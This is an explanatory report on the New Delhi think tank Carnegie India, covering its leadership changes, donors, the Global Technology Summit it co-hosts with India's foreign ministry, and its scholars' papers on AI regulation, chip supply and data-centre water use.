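# Carnegie India: its leadership, the Global Technology Summit and its work on AI governance

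## What is Carnegie India, and who has led it?

Carnegie India is a think tank in New Delhi that opened in April 2016 and works on technology, political economy and security. It is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation founded in 1910 and based in Washington. Its main public event is the Global Technology Summit, a conference on technology and geopolitics that it holds with India's foreign ministry. Its scholars also write about how India should build and regulate artificial intelligence, and the centre had a part in the AI Impact Summit, the international meeting that India hosted in February 2026. Anit Mukherjee, a former army officer who studies relations between soldiers and civilian governments, became director in July 2026.

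The Carnegie Endowment announced Carnegie India on 12 January 2016 as its sixth international centre, counting Washington as well as Beijing, Beirut, Brussels and Moscow. According to the Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), Indian experts were to lead and staff the centre, with special emphasis on bringing on young Indian scholars. Igoe (2016) noted in *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership* that it was the Endowment's first new branch since the Beijing one in 2010. The Moscow centre had to close after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Endowment set up a replacement in Berlin. The China centre is now registered in Singapore.

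The New Delhi office opened on 6 April 2016, and Carnegie India (2016) published Subrahmanyam Jaishankar's remarks for the occasion. Jaishankar was then foreign secretary, the most senior civil servant in the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA), India's foreign ministry. He is now its minister. The MEA conducts India's diplomacy, including its technology agreements with other countries, and co-hosts the Global Technology Summit. A different ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), is responsible for AI policy.

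### The three programmes

Carnegie India divides its research into three programmes. Political Economy covers economic regulation, how public institutions work, and sectors such as finance and land. Security Studies covers India's foreign and defence policy, especially its relationship with China, its borders and the Indo-Pacific. The Technology and Society Program is the broadest. It covers data governance and privacy, semiconductors and defence technology, AI and biosafety, India's technology partnerships with the United States and the European Union, and digital public infrastructure.

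Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems on which both governments and companies can build services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, an identity number that a bank or welfare office can check electronically, and the Unified Payments Interface, which lets customers of different banks pay one another from their phones. A firm offering small loans, for example, can use these systems to confirm a borrower's identity and send the money, instead of building its own. India also exports DPI as part of its diplomacy. When the Endowment announced Mukherjee's appointment, its vice president for studies, Evan Feigenbaum, said that the India story was increasingly about how ideas and platforms developed there could travel to other parts of the world.

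### From Mohan to Mukherjee

C. Raja Mohan, the founding director, was a foreign policy scholar and longtime newspaper journalist. He had been a professor of South Asian studies at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi and at the Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, and had sat on India's National Security Advisory Board. He had been Washington correspondent and diplomatic editor of *The Hindu*, and he wrote a column for the *Indian Express*. The managing director, Shivnath Thukral, had spent fifteen years as an anchor and business analyst at the news channel NDTV and had then run corporate branding and strategic initiatives at the conglomerate Essar.

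The 2016 research agenda put the political economy of reform first, foreign and security policy second, and innovation and technology last. The reports on Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* page go back to 2016, though, so the technology conference dates from Mohan's first year and was already running when his successor took over.

That successor was Rudra Chaudhuri, a historian of diplomacy, whom the Endowment named on 3 July 2018. Mohan moved to Singapore to direct the Institute of South Asian Studies and kept a nonresident post with the Endowment. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India* (2018), Chaudhuri had taught South Asian security at King's College London since 2009 and had founded a diplomatic academy there for the British Foreign Office. His book *Forged in Crisis* is about relations between India and the United States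 since 1947. Little of this earlier work concerned technology, but his later Carnegie profile lists emerging technologies and DPI among his research interests, and under him they became a large part of the centre's work.

The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) shows how far this had gone. Much of the centre's work on relations with the United States that year concerned two joint schemes, INDUS-X for defence innovation and Bio-X for biotechnology. An official factsheet named Carnegie India among the institutes that would help carry out INDUS-X. The centre's scholars also worked with officials of both governments to develop Bio-X, which then appeared in a joint factsheet in June 2024. In October the centre and the MEA held the first GTS Innovation Dialogue, a smaller event in Bengaluru about DPI and AI, and during the year its scholars also studied models for national AI regulation.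 The other two programmes each held a dialogue too. The Endowment wrote this account partly to thank its donors, so it probably presents the centre's role as favourably as possible.

Chaudhuri left in late January or early February 2026, apparently just before the AI Impact Summit, after more than seven years in charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri* profile still listed him as director on 23 January. The Endowment announced his successor on 3 February, and by 12 February it had changed his title to "Former Director" and added that he was no longer with Carnegie India. Neither the announcement nor the profile gives a reason for his departure, and the profile lists no new post. The two outside positions on it, a visiting fellowship at King's and a seat on an advisory board at La Trobe University in Australia, were already listed while he was director.

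Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States and France, filled in. The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) describes his part in the interim as "a leadership role" but does not call him acting director. The centre was therefore under interim leadership during the summit and for the five months after the announcement.

Mukherjee, like Chaudhuri, came from King's College London, where he was a senior lecturer at the India Institute. He had earlier worked at the Rajaratnam School in Singapore and at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi. His main book, *The Absent Dialogue* (2019), examines how India's politicians, bureaucrats and armed forces deal with one another and how this affects military effectiveness. He has also co-edited two volumes on naval strategy and maritime competition. All three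 permanent directors made their names in foreign and security policy, so the centre depends on the scholars below the director for its expertise on AI. Mukherjee has not been in post long enough to show whether he will keep technology as prominent as Chaudhuri made it.

### The parent in Washington

Neither the Endowment nor Carnegie India takes institutional positions on public policy. Each publication carries a notice that the views in it are the author's, and a colleague is free to publish the opposite. Scholars can also help officials design a policy, as they did with Bio-X.

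The Endowment itself changed leaders in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, was its president at the time of the AI Impact Summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced on 15 January that he would step down in July and return to Stanford University to lead a social-science research centre and a scholarship programme. On 21 January he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The Trust, which is outside the company's management, selects members of the company's board and advises on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic (2026).

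Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported on 4 August that Anthropic had hired Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, answering to its president, Daniela Amodei. The job covers policy and relations with governments worldwide, and Anthropic said he had given up his seat on the Trust to take it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced on 11 June that Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, would succeed him there, starting on 28 September.

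For about six months, including the month of the summit in New Delhi, the head of Carnegie India's parent organisation therefore also helped to oversee Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The connection is relevant to reading the centre's work on AI, but it is not evidence that Anthropic shaped that work. None of the announcements about Cuéllar's roles at the company mentions the Indian centre.

### Who pays

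A Founders Committee of private Indian and international donors funded the centre's creation. Its co-chairs were Naresh Chandra, a former Indian cabinet secretary and ambassador to Washington, and Frank Wisner, a former American ambassador to India. One founding donor was the industrialist Ratan Tata, who had earlier joined the Carnegie Endowment's board of trustees (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). He died in October 2024.

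The Endowment publishes a yearly list of donors, grouped by size of gift, with the programme or centre that each gift supported. The list for the year to June 2024 had eighteen entries for Carnegie India.

| Amount given | Donors to Carnegie India, July 2023 to June 2024 |
|---|---|
| $250,000 to $549,999 | Tata Education and Development Trust |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Chandra Kant Birla, Sunil Bharti Mittal, Sunil Kant Munjal |
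| $25,000 to $99,999 | Facebook India, Google India, Microsoft India, Salesforce India, India's Ministry of External Affairs, Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, Nandan Nilekani |
| $5,000 to $24,999 | Amazon (two Indian subsidiaries), LinkedIn India, Qualcomm India, SAP India, Shriram Value Services, WM Global Technology Services India |

The bands add up to between $760,000 and about $2.2 million. The whole Endowment spent $49.9 million that year. Indian business families and their foundations were the largest donors, and Birla and Munjal were also trustees of the Endowment. Nilekani co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, so he has a long-standing interest in the DPI that the centre studies.

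Nine of the eighteen entries are Indian subsidiaries of foreign technology companies, several of which have a direct stake in how India regulates data and AI. Together they gave at least $125,000 and at most about $525,000. Because donations are listed only in bands, their share of the listed total could be anything from 7 to 45 percent. The MEA's contribution was at most about an eighth of the total, so the centre did not depend on it, but the ministry also co-hosted the centre's main conference and helped make the foreign policy that its scholars assess.

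The Carnegie Endowment has rules meant to keep such relationships from affecting its research. Its *Support Carnegie* page states that donors may not approve drafts, choose who takes part in a project or influence its findings, and that the Endowment refuses money with conditions attached, including anything resembling a fee for a service. It takes government money only from liberal democracies with "aligned interests", relying on outside assessments such as Freedom House's. The Endowment wrote these rules and enforces them itself, and they cannot ensure that scholars never choose a subject or soften a criticism with a partner in mind.

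This matters most for digital public infrastructure (DPI). Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India* page, which lists the centre among the organisations the foundation supports, describes its work in the centre's own voice as "advancing the development" of DPI, through research and by bringing governments, funders and companies together. A centre that describes its purpose this way has in effect taken a side on whether the model is worth spreading, whatever its rule on institutional positions, though it can still study DPI seriously.

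Some details of Carnegie India's funding remain undisclosed. The foundation's page does not give the amount of its support. The Endowment's annual report only has accounts for the whole organisation, so it shows neither Carnegie India's budget nor how much of the Endowment's general funding goes to it. Donors can remain anonymous with the board's approval, though the Endowment says this is rare. The donor list does not separate money for research from money for events. Carnegie India's *GTS Report 2025* (2025) credits a "philanthropy partner" and "summit partners" alongside the MEA, but the annual list for 2023–24 has no separate heading for the conference and does not show what the ministry's contribution was for.

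## What is the Global Technology Summit, and what does India's government get from it?

Carnegie India organises the Global Technology Summit (GTS), and the Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) co-hosts it. The summit began in December 2016 in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software industry, and the tenth took place in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. It gives the ministry a regular chance to present India's technology policy to foreign governments and companies, while Carnegie India does the organising and private sponsors help pay for it.

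### Public panels and private meetings

People can register for the summit's public speeches, interviews and panels, and attend in person or watch online. Officials, executives and specialists also meet privately in smaller groups. According to Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025), 2,002 people attended the public sessions at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi on 11 and 12 April 2025, at which 98 people spoke. More than 180 people took part in eight private discussions, on subjects from nuclear power to farming. Five of these took place on 10 April, the day before the public sessions began. Students from law, engineering and policy schools could attend public and private sessions as "Young Ambassadors".

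On 9 April Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank that works on relations with Europe, also held an invitation-only forum for officials, companies and researchers from India, Europe and the United States. It followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, opened it by describing the country's dealings with China, Russia, Europe and the United States.

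Two of the closed discussions were "Track 1.5" talks between India and the United States, in which officials can try out ideas with business people and academics without committing their governments. One was about the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients, and the other was about how to build American AI infrastructure in India. Participants in the second saw power, finance and regulation as the main obstacles. They also wanted Washington to simplify its AI Diffusion Rules, which limited how many advanced chips India could buy, and to keep open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, free of export controls.

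Another private session was about the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026. The session's title, "From Action to Impact", referred to the previous summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, and to India's, which became the AI Impact Summit. Participants wanted the summit to include small firms, smaller Indian cities and developing countries. They discussed AI for farming, health and education, ways to finance such projects, the effect of export controls, and how to keep up the commitments from earlier summits.

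Two days later S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), called in a public speech for the same summit to show working innovations and address the cost and shortage of computing power. The private session gave outsiders a chance to comment on the summit about ten months beforehand, while officials were still explaining what it would be for. Carnegie India published a summary of the discussion but no list of participants, so it is unclear how many of the summit's planners heard it.

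### When the ministry became co-host

The MEA has taken part in the summit from the beginning, but probably not always as co-host. The Embassy of India, Lima's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), a notice from that November, says Carnegie India had held the summit in collaboration with the ministry every year since 2016. But Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016) credits the ministry with support, and the 2017 agenda from Carnegie India (2017) names no co-host. By December 2021 the ministry was co-host, according to a sponsored article, BloombergQuint's *Carnegie India’s Global Technology Summit Lays Roadmaps For Global Meets Local*. The ministry thus seems to have formally become co-host between the second summit and the sixth.

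Senior diplomats were speaking at the summit well before then. S. Jaishankar, then foreign secretary, addressed the first one and opened the second, in 2017, in a conversation with Japan's ambassador. FORCE's *Global Technology Summit held with focus on “Technology and Society”* (2018) reported that A. Gitesh Sarma, one of the ministry's secretaries, gave the 2018 keynote. The agenda in Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) lists a ten-minute video message from Jaishankar, by then foreign minister, followed by a keynote from another MEA secretary, T. S. Tirumurti.

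The ministry's most visible contribution is still the speakers it provides. Five of its ministers and officials spoke in public at the 2025 summit, as did five officials from MeitY, commerce minister Piyush Goyal and the government's principal scientific adviser. Carnegie India handles the practical arrangements, and invited firms to bid for the production, technology and management work for the 2026 summit. Neither host has published how they agree on the agenda or how much of the cost the ministry covers.

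### Sponsors on the stage

Much of the other money comes from companies. In 2025, Tata Trusts was the "philanthropy partner", and the eleven "summit partners" were Meta, Salesforce, Google, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services, LinkedIn, Mastercard, IBM, SAP, Qualcomm and Amazon. All but Qualcomm had at least one employee among the public speakers. Four of the seven speakers on the main AI panel came from sponsoring companies. Two of the five speakers on the panel about India's new data protection rules came from Meta and Amazon.

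This does not prove that companies get a place because they sponsor the summit. These are among the largest technology companies operating in India, and an organiser with no sponsors might well invite them. The Carnegie Endowment's rules also bar donors from choosing who takes part in a project. But a company that pays for the summit can expect to meet its regulators there, even if nobody promises this.

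Company speakers also appeared in 2017, when the five speakers on the data panel included Rob Sherman, Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, and Sunil Abraham, who then ran the Center for Internet and Society, an Indian research group. Both men returned in 2025 as representatives of Meta.

### From the digital economy to geopolitics

| Edition | Date | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6–7 December 2016 | The Future of India's Digital Economy |
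| Third | 17–19 December 2018 | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right |
| Sixth | 14–16 December 2021 | Global Meets Local |
| Seventh | 29 November–1 December 2022 | Geopolitics of technology |
| Ninth | 10–12 April 2025 | Sambhavna ("possibilities") |
| Tenth | 2–4 December 2026 | Pravaah ("flow") |

The early summits were mainly about India's own economy. At the first one, Jaishankar spoke about using technological change to speed up development, according to CIOReview's *Foreign Secretary Dr. S. Jaishankar stresses the need for better engagement* (2016). The 2017 programme covered digital payments, electric vehicles, patents, biotechnology and "smart cities". No session was specifically about AI, though the data panel was to consider algorithms that discriminate.

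Foreign policy became more prominent over the next few years. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, spoke in 2021. The geopolitics of technology was the summit's theme in 2022, when it had moved to New Delhi and had both public and closed sessions. One closed session covered privacy in the design of digital systems, according to Datasphere Initiative's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022). The 2023 edition had sessions on AI regulation and computing power. In April 2025 about a third of the 26 public sessions were about AI, and others covered American tariffs, security in space and India's technology agreements with Washington and Brussels.

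Carnegie India calls the summit annual, but no edition is dated 2024, so the 2026 summit was the tenth, not the eleventh. In October 2024 it instead held the first GTS Innovation Dialogue, which Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024) describes as two days made up mostly of closed-door workshops and roundtables. The ninth and tenth summits were twenty months apart, with a second Innovation Dialogue between them in December 2025.

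### The tenth summit

The 2026 summit was the first with Anit Mukherjee as director. The hosts expected more than 350 speakers and participants from over 20 countries, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026). The 2025 total of 2,002 counted everyone who came, so the lower figure does not mean the audience had shrunk. The hosts planned 10 closed sessions and more than 25 public ones, close to the size of the 2025 programme. The four subjects were AI at scale, strategic technology partnerships, security and geopolitics, and digital governance and society.

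"Pravaah" referred to the flow of technology, data and ideas across borders, but the programme was as much about the risks of relying on that flow. Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) describes the focus as building up partnerships at a time of "de-risking", when governments and companies are trying to depend less on suppliers they do not trust.

Jaishankar gave the main speech on 3 December. Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reported that he described the emerging world order as an "unstable equilibrium", in which technology spreads too quickly and unevenly for any country to control events as tightly as before. He said that governments and a few institutions had kept nuclear and space technology to themselves. Today's technology is commercial and often open source, he said, so there was no "Alamogordo moment" (the first nuclear test, in 1945) or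 "Sputnik moment" (the first satellite, in 1957).

He gave the example of the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who have used AI to make up for their smaller resources. He also drew on the fighting in Ukraine, the Gulf and the Red Sea, where each new capability soon led to a response. He concluded that governments have to work out which technologies add most to their national power. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reported that he expected AI to reshape the global order and thought India needed stronger capabilities of its own and partners it could trust. Hindustan Times' *Indians must leverage diversity and talent to stay ahead* (2026) reported that he also wanted Indians to use their talent and diversity.

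The speech was gloomier than the one he had given in April 2025, when he talked about India's chance to skip stages of development and its strengths in talent and data. His claim that technology is spreading applies more to using AI than to developing it. An armed group can adapt a model that someone else has trained, but only a few companies can build the most advanced ones. India could therefore use plenty of AI and still depend heavily on foreign suppliers.

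### The argument over digital sovereignty

That dependence was the subject of a panel the same day, "Digital Sovereignty: Balancing Autonomy and Access". Digital sovereignty means a country's control over the technology it depends on, including its freedom to change suppliers. One speaker was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former president of the Carnegie Endowment and now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. According to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026), he said that India had to be part of the AI debate, which could not be only about the United States and China. He also argued that democracies should stay at the frontier of AI even if this sometimes required export controls, because a model that can find flaws in software can also help someone exploit them.

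This is in some tension with Jaishankar's speech. If technology spreads as fast as the minister said, export controls can delay other countries but not stop them for long. A delay may still be useful if it gives people time to repair vulnerable software. The harder problem for India is that Washington decides whether to control American chips or models, and India would have no vote even if it had more say in the debate. Participants in the private talks of April 2025 had already complained that American limits were holding back AI infrastructure in India.

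The other company speakers had different ideas of what makes a country dependent:

- Kishore Balaji of IBM India thought that sovereignty was about control and choice, not isolation. A technology system built entirely at home might be neither possible nor necessary, and India could combine foreign infrastructure with its own data, models and skilled workers.
- Ashish Arora, who runs Nxtra, the data-centre business of the telecoms company Airtel, expected much of the growth in India's data centres to come from customers abroad. The country would therefore have to stay open to foreign technology, with tighter controls for sectors such as defence and banking.
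- Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which develops the open-source Firefox browser, said that closed systems create dependence and open ones create capacity. Governments should consider what it would cost them to change supplier.

If a ministry runs a public service on a foreign company's AI model, Balaji would want it to keep control of its data and have other models to choose from. Griffin would add that having other models is of little use if switching is too expensive. Her test is more demanding, and a government could apply it before signing a contract. Neither test fully deals with export controls, which could affect several American suppliers at once.

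Each speaker's position also suited their employer. Anthropic develops frontier models, IBM sells systems that combine a customer's own computers with outside services, Nxtra rents out data centres, and Mozilla promotes open-source software. The fifth organisation on the panel was the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank. The panel discussed the dependence of Indian ministries, banks and hospitals but included no one from any of them.

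Other foreign guests agreed that complete self-reliance was unrealistic. Lauren Piper of Rhodium Group, an American research firm, said in IANS's *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities* (2026) that countries could only manage their dependencies to reduce the risk, and that even the United States relies on China in several areas. Fabro Steibel, who directs the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, said that India and Brazil both wanted to create technology, not just consume it, and that he hoped they would work together.

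### What each host gains

Both hosts treat the summit as their own. The official statement that IANS reported on 1 December called it India's flagship "geo-technology dialogue", while Carnegie India calls it its own flagship event. The ministry benefits because the think tank's name makes the summit look less like a government conference and brings in foreign experts whose praise the Indian press then reports. The Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) also took up Jaishankar's message on 5 December, concluding that India's best course was to become a dependable supplier where it is strong and to work with trusted countries at the technological frontier.

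The summit gives Carnegie India access to officials and executives. A minister's presence gives ambassadors and executives a reason to come, and officials who speak in public may also join the private discussions, where Carnegie India's scholars can hear what governments want. This access makes the event more attractive to sponsors.

The drawbacks of co-hosting are harder to see, because they would mostly be things that do not happen. The Carnegie Endowment's published agenda for 2025 shows that Rudra Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, interviewed Jaishankar on stage, so one host was questioning the other. Participants did criticise the government that year. Speakers wanted India to overhaul its national AI programme, fund it properly and cut bureaucracy, and one closed group called the law on nuclear liability a major bottleneck. But a government keen on technology can easily accept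 complaints that it is too slow or spends too little. No public session was about state surveillance or internet shutdowns, where criticism would have been less welcome. The organisers may have had other priorities, but a summit without a ministry as co-host could take up such subjects at less risk.

### Could it happen only in India?

Chaudhuri made a larger claim for the summit in a 2025 column for ThePrint, one of the event's media partners. He argued that exchanges of this kind were possible only in India. The claim has some merit, because India is on working terms with Washington, Brussels and Moscow, and many developing countries are interested in its digital public infrastructure (DPI). In 2025, officials from Uganda, Nigeria, Malawi and the Dominican Republic compared their own systems on a single panel, and German and Australian officials and a former White House official also spoke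 at the conference.

The guest list was still narrower than the claim implies. The public agenda for 2025 had no speaker from a Chinese or Russian institution, even on the panel about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. For 2026, the official statement named eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The summit looks more like a meeting of India's preferred technology partners, with a substantial group from developing countries, than a place where rivals talk.

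The format is not unique either. The earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France also brought governments and companies together. Within India, the MEA has co-hosted events with other think tanks. In February 2017, it and Gateway House, a foreign policy institute, held a conference on geoeconomics for 370 delegates from 22 countries.

### Attendance and results

Carnegie India's evidence for the success of the 2025 summit is mostly about its audience. It counted more than 6,400 registrations and 1,100 news articles. It also reported 2.7 million total video views and a total viewership of over 8 million, two figures that do not fit together well. More than half of the 2.7 million views came through the news agency ANI, and only 96,454 came from Carnegie India's own YouTube channel. Even accurate audience figures would not show that the summit had changed a policy.

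The same report lists many recommendations but no agreement between governments from the event. Some recommendations matched official policy, which makes their effect hard to judge. For example, the closed group on nuclear power wanted India to amend its liability law, but Jaishankar also said on stage that the law needed amending. Participants in the AI talks wanted Washington to relax its chip rules, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw them. But American chip companies had been lobbying for that since before the summit, so the timing alone does not show that the talks in New Delhi made a difference.

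## What do Carnegie India's scholars argue about AI and technology diplomacy?

Carnegie India takes no institutional position on AI. Most of its scholars want India to adopt AI quickly and regulate it lightly, but some warn that the country is short of the water, electricity and industrial capacity its plans require. Their work on regulation has had the clearest connection to official policy, because one of the scholars who wrote it later helped draft India's AI guidelines.

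### Existing laws first

Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu wrote the centre's two main papers on regulation in 2024. Sahu was a senior research analyst. Mohanty, a lawyer, led the centre's work on AI policy and had earlier run Google's public policy in India, according to his Carnegie Endowment profile.

In *India's AI Strategy*, published in February, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) argued that India was encouraging AI without a coherent strategy for regulating it. The government was responding to deepfakes, for example, with one-off advisories and legal threats. In March, it ordered companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism.

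For their longer paper in November, Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*, interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. They proposed that the government first work out what its current laws cover and then treat each risk accordingly:

- Some risks need no new regulation. Consumer law already covers misleading advertisements for AI products, retraining is a better answer to job losses, and superintelligence is not yet pressing.
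- For deepfakes, the law mostly exists, but the government should make clear which companies it applies to and when they are liable.
- New rules may be necessary where people have no remedy. Mohanty and Sahu suggested a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation for the misuse of AI.

One of their interviewees described a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and then uses it to train an AI model without telling the patient. Because the patient consented to the original collection, a law based on consent may give little protection.

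Mohanty and Sahu recommended self-regulation for at least six to twelve months. Companies would make voluntary commitments on testing, misinformation, privacy and security, while the government acquired legal powers to impose duties later if it found evidence of harm. They thought binding rules would be premature because nobody had properly assessed the risks in India or shown that the benefits would justify the cost to businesses. They also rejected co-regulation, in which the government endorses or oversees industry standards, because earlier Indian attempts had suffered from conflicts of interest and officials' reluctance to give up authority.

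Some of the people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed criticized their approach. One objected that those who profit from a technology should not decide its future, and another that voluntary promises do little to separate good companies from bad ones. The approach also relied heavily on existing laws, but interviewees said the government lacked technical expertise and investigative powers and enforced its rules inconsistently. Mohanty and Sahu accepted this, and proposed either giving more resources to MeitY, the ministry in charge of AI policy, or creating a new regulator.

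### The 2025 guidelines

MeitY published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025, almost a year after the second paper. The guidelines reached the same main conclusion but differed on how the government should organise itself.

| Subject | Mohanty and Sahu, November 2024 | MeitY, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Not for now | Not for now |
| First step for companies | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary measures, some of which may become mandatory |
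| Liability | Update the Information Technology Act to cover AI developers and deployers | The same, with liability in proportion to role, risk and care taken |
| Coordination | The Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat | A new AI Governance Group under the Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Enforcement | A stronger MeitY or a new regulator | Existing regulators in each sector |
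| Evidence of harm | Market studies and a risk assessment | A national database of AI incidents, with no penalty for reporting |

Some of the wording is also the same. Mohanty and Sahu named five categories of risk: malicious uses, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and loss of control. The guidelines list these in the same order, add national security as a sixth, and cite the paper. Two annexes reuse material from the paper without crediting it. One, on how current laws apply to AI harms, repeats all six rows of a table in the paper and adds one about manipulation of the securities market. The other reuses much of the paper's wording on AI rules in Canada, Singapore, Britain and the European Union.

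Mohanty's seat on the drafting committee probably explains the overlap. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists him among the eleven people who drafted the guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee, whose other members included officials, a Microsoft researcher and Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who had written a 2023 Carnegie India paper on digital public infrastructure (DPI) with Rudra Chaudhuri and Keyzom Ngodup Massally. The guidelines cite that paper too.

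The government listed Mohanty on the committee as a nonresident fellow of NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, and he did not officially represent Carnegie India. The Carnegie Endowment's profile says he has left the centre but gives no date, while an undated profile, IIT Madras' *Amlan Mohanty*, calls him a nonresident scholar at the centre. He may therefore still have been connected with it when he joined the committee. In April 2026 Anthropic appointed him to lead its policy work in India, according to CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026), four months before it hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

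The paper supplied categories and reference material for the guidelines, but the basic approach predated it. Officials and companies already favoured light regulation when Mohanty and Sahu interviewed them, and a government subcommittee had prepared a draft report before the paper came out. The guidelines' seven principles came from a Reserve Bank of India committee.

### Computing power as bargaining power

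The centre's scholars saw gaps in India's AI plans beyond regulation. In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, Suri (2025) pointed to talent, data and research. Mohanty and Sahu had recommended in early 2024 that India measure its computing power and its likely needs before deciding which chips to subsidise.

Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the centre, writes about hardware supply in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), a collection of essays by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues published two months after the AI Impact Summit. He distinguishes between sharing computing power within India and securing it from abroad. In December 2025 the Principal Scientific Adviser's office proposed treating computing power, data and models as shared public goods. That could help an Indian start-up get time on chips already in the country, but it would not help India buy more chips.

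Bhandari would rather India become important in one part of the supply chain, and use that position to negotiate for access to the rest, than try to make everything itself. Colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment call this strategy "leveraging bottlenecks". To find the right part, India would first have to map the demand for chips, circuit boards, server racks, cooling systems and transformers. He points out that when the conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted supplies, the petroleum ministry ordered oil and gas companies to report their production, stocks and consumption. India could collect similar data on hardware before a crisis.

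Bhandari's main candidate is the packaging and testing of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. After a factory has made a chip, another plant can enclose it, connect it and check that it works. This is easier than manufacturing the advanced graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train AI models. Data centres are also using more CPUs, and he expects this trend to help India if more of the industry's work shifts from training models to running them.

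He sees another opening in Apple, whose manufacturing in India accounts for $50 billion of exports. Apple's chips come from more than a dozen plants of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so India might move from assembling phones to supplying parts of the wider chip business. This would also require trade reform, including easier imports of components, because India has only a small role in international supply chains.

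The plan has a weakness, though. CPU packaging is less demanding than making GPUs, which makes it possible for India to enter the business but also for buyers to find other suppliers. Taiwan, China and Malaysia already do a great deal of this work. A large packaging industry would bring jobs and exports, but it would give India bargaining power only if customers could not easily replace Indian suppliers, for example because they had become unusually cheap or reliable. Bhandari does not show that India is close to that position. He acknowledges that investment in AI could fall sharply, but regards that as a reason to choose carefully which parts of the industry to enter.

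In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment rather than the Indian centre, Joshi (2026) draws a similar conclusion from India and the United Arab Emirates. She argues that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they do not have to depend on the United States or China. Bhandari has since returned to the subject in *Build, Not Buy*, where he urges India to ask what the world needs from it, as well as what applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure.

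### Water and electricity for data centres

Computing power also needs buildings, electricity and cooling. Around the time of the AI Impact Summit, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for data centres and related infrastructure, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. In Singh and colleagues' collection, Adarsh Ranjan, a research analyst, argues that India should set binding conditions on water and energy before companies build data centres, because changing a finished one is harder.

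He points out that the current rules impose very few requirements. India has no national policy on building and running data centres, and its environmental law does not specifically require a full impact assessment for them. MeitY's 2023 guidelines on energy efficiency are only advisory. The states compete for investment with cheap land, subsidies and lower electricity tariffs, and the few that mention sustainability mostly offer incentives for it.

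Ranjan's water figures are inconsistent. He estimates that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt of capacity, and puts India's total capacity at about 1,500 megawatts in 2025 and 9,000 in 2030. Multiplying the per-megawatt figure by these capacities gives much less water than the national totals in the same essay.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,500 megawatts | 9,000 megawatts |
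| Water use at 25.5 million litres per megawatt | 38 billion litres | 230 billion litres |
| Water use according to Ranjan | 150 billion litres | 358 billion litres |
| Water per megawatt that his totals imply | 100 million litres | 40 million litres |

Ranjan's total for 2025 is almost four times what his own rate would produce. The larger figures may include water that power stations use to generate the electricity, but he does not say so. He also does not explain why water use per megawatt would fall by 60 percent in five years. The two sets of numbers were probably estimated using different methods, so neither is a sound basis for a limit on water use.

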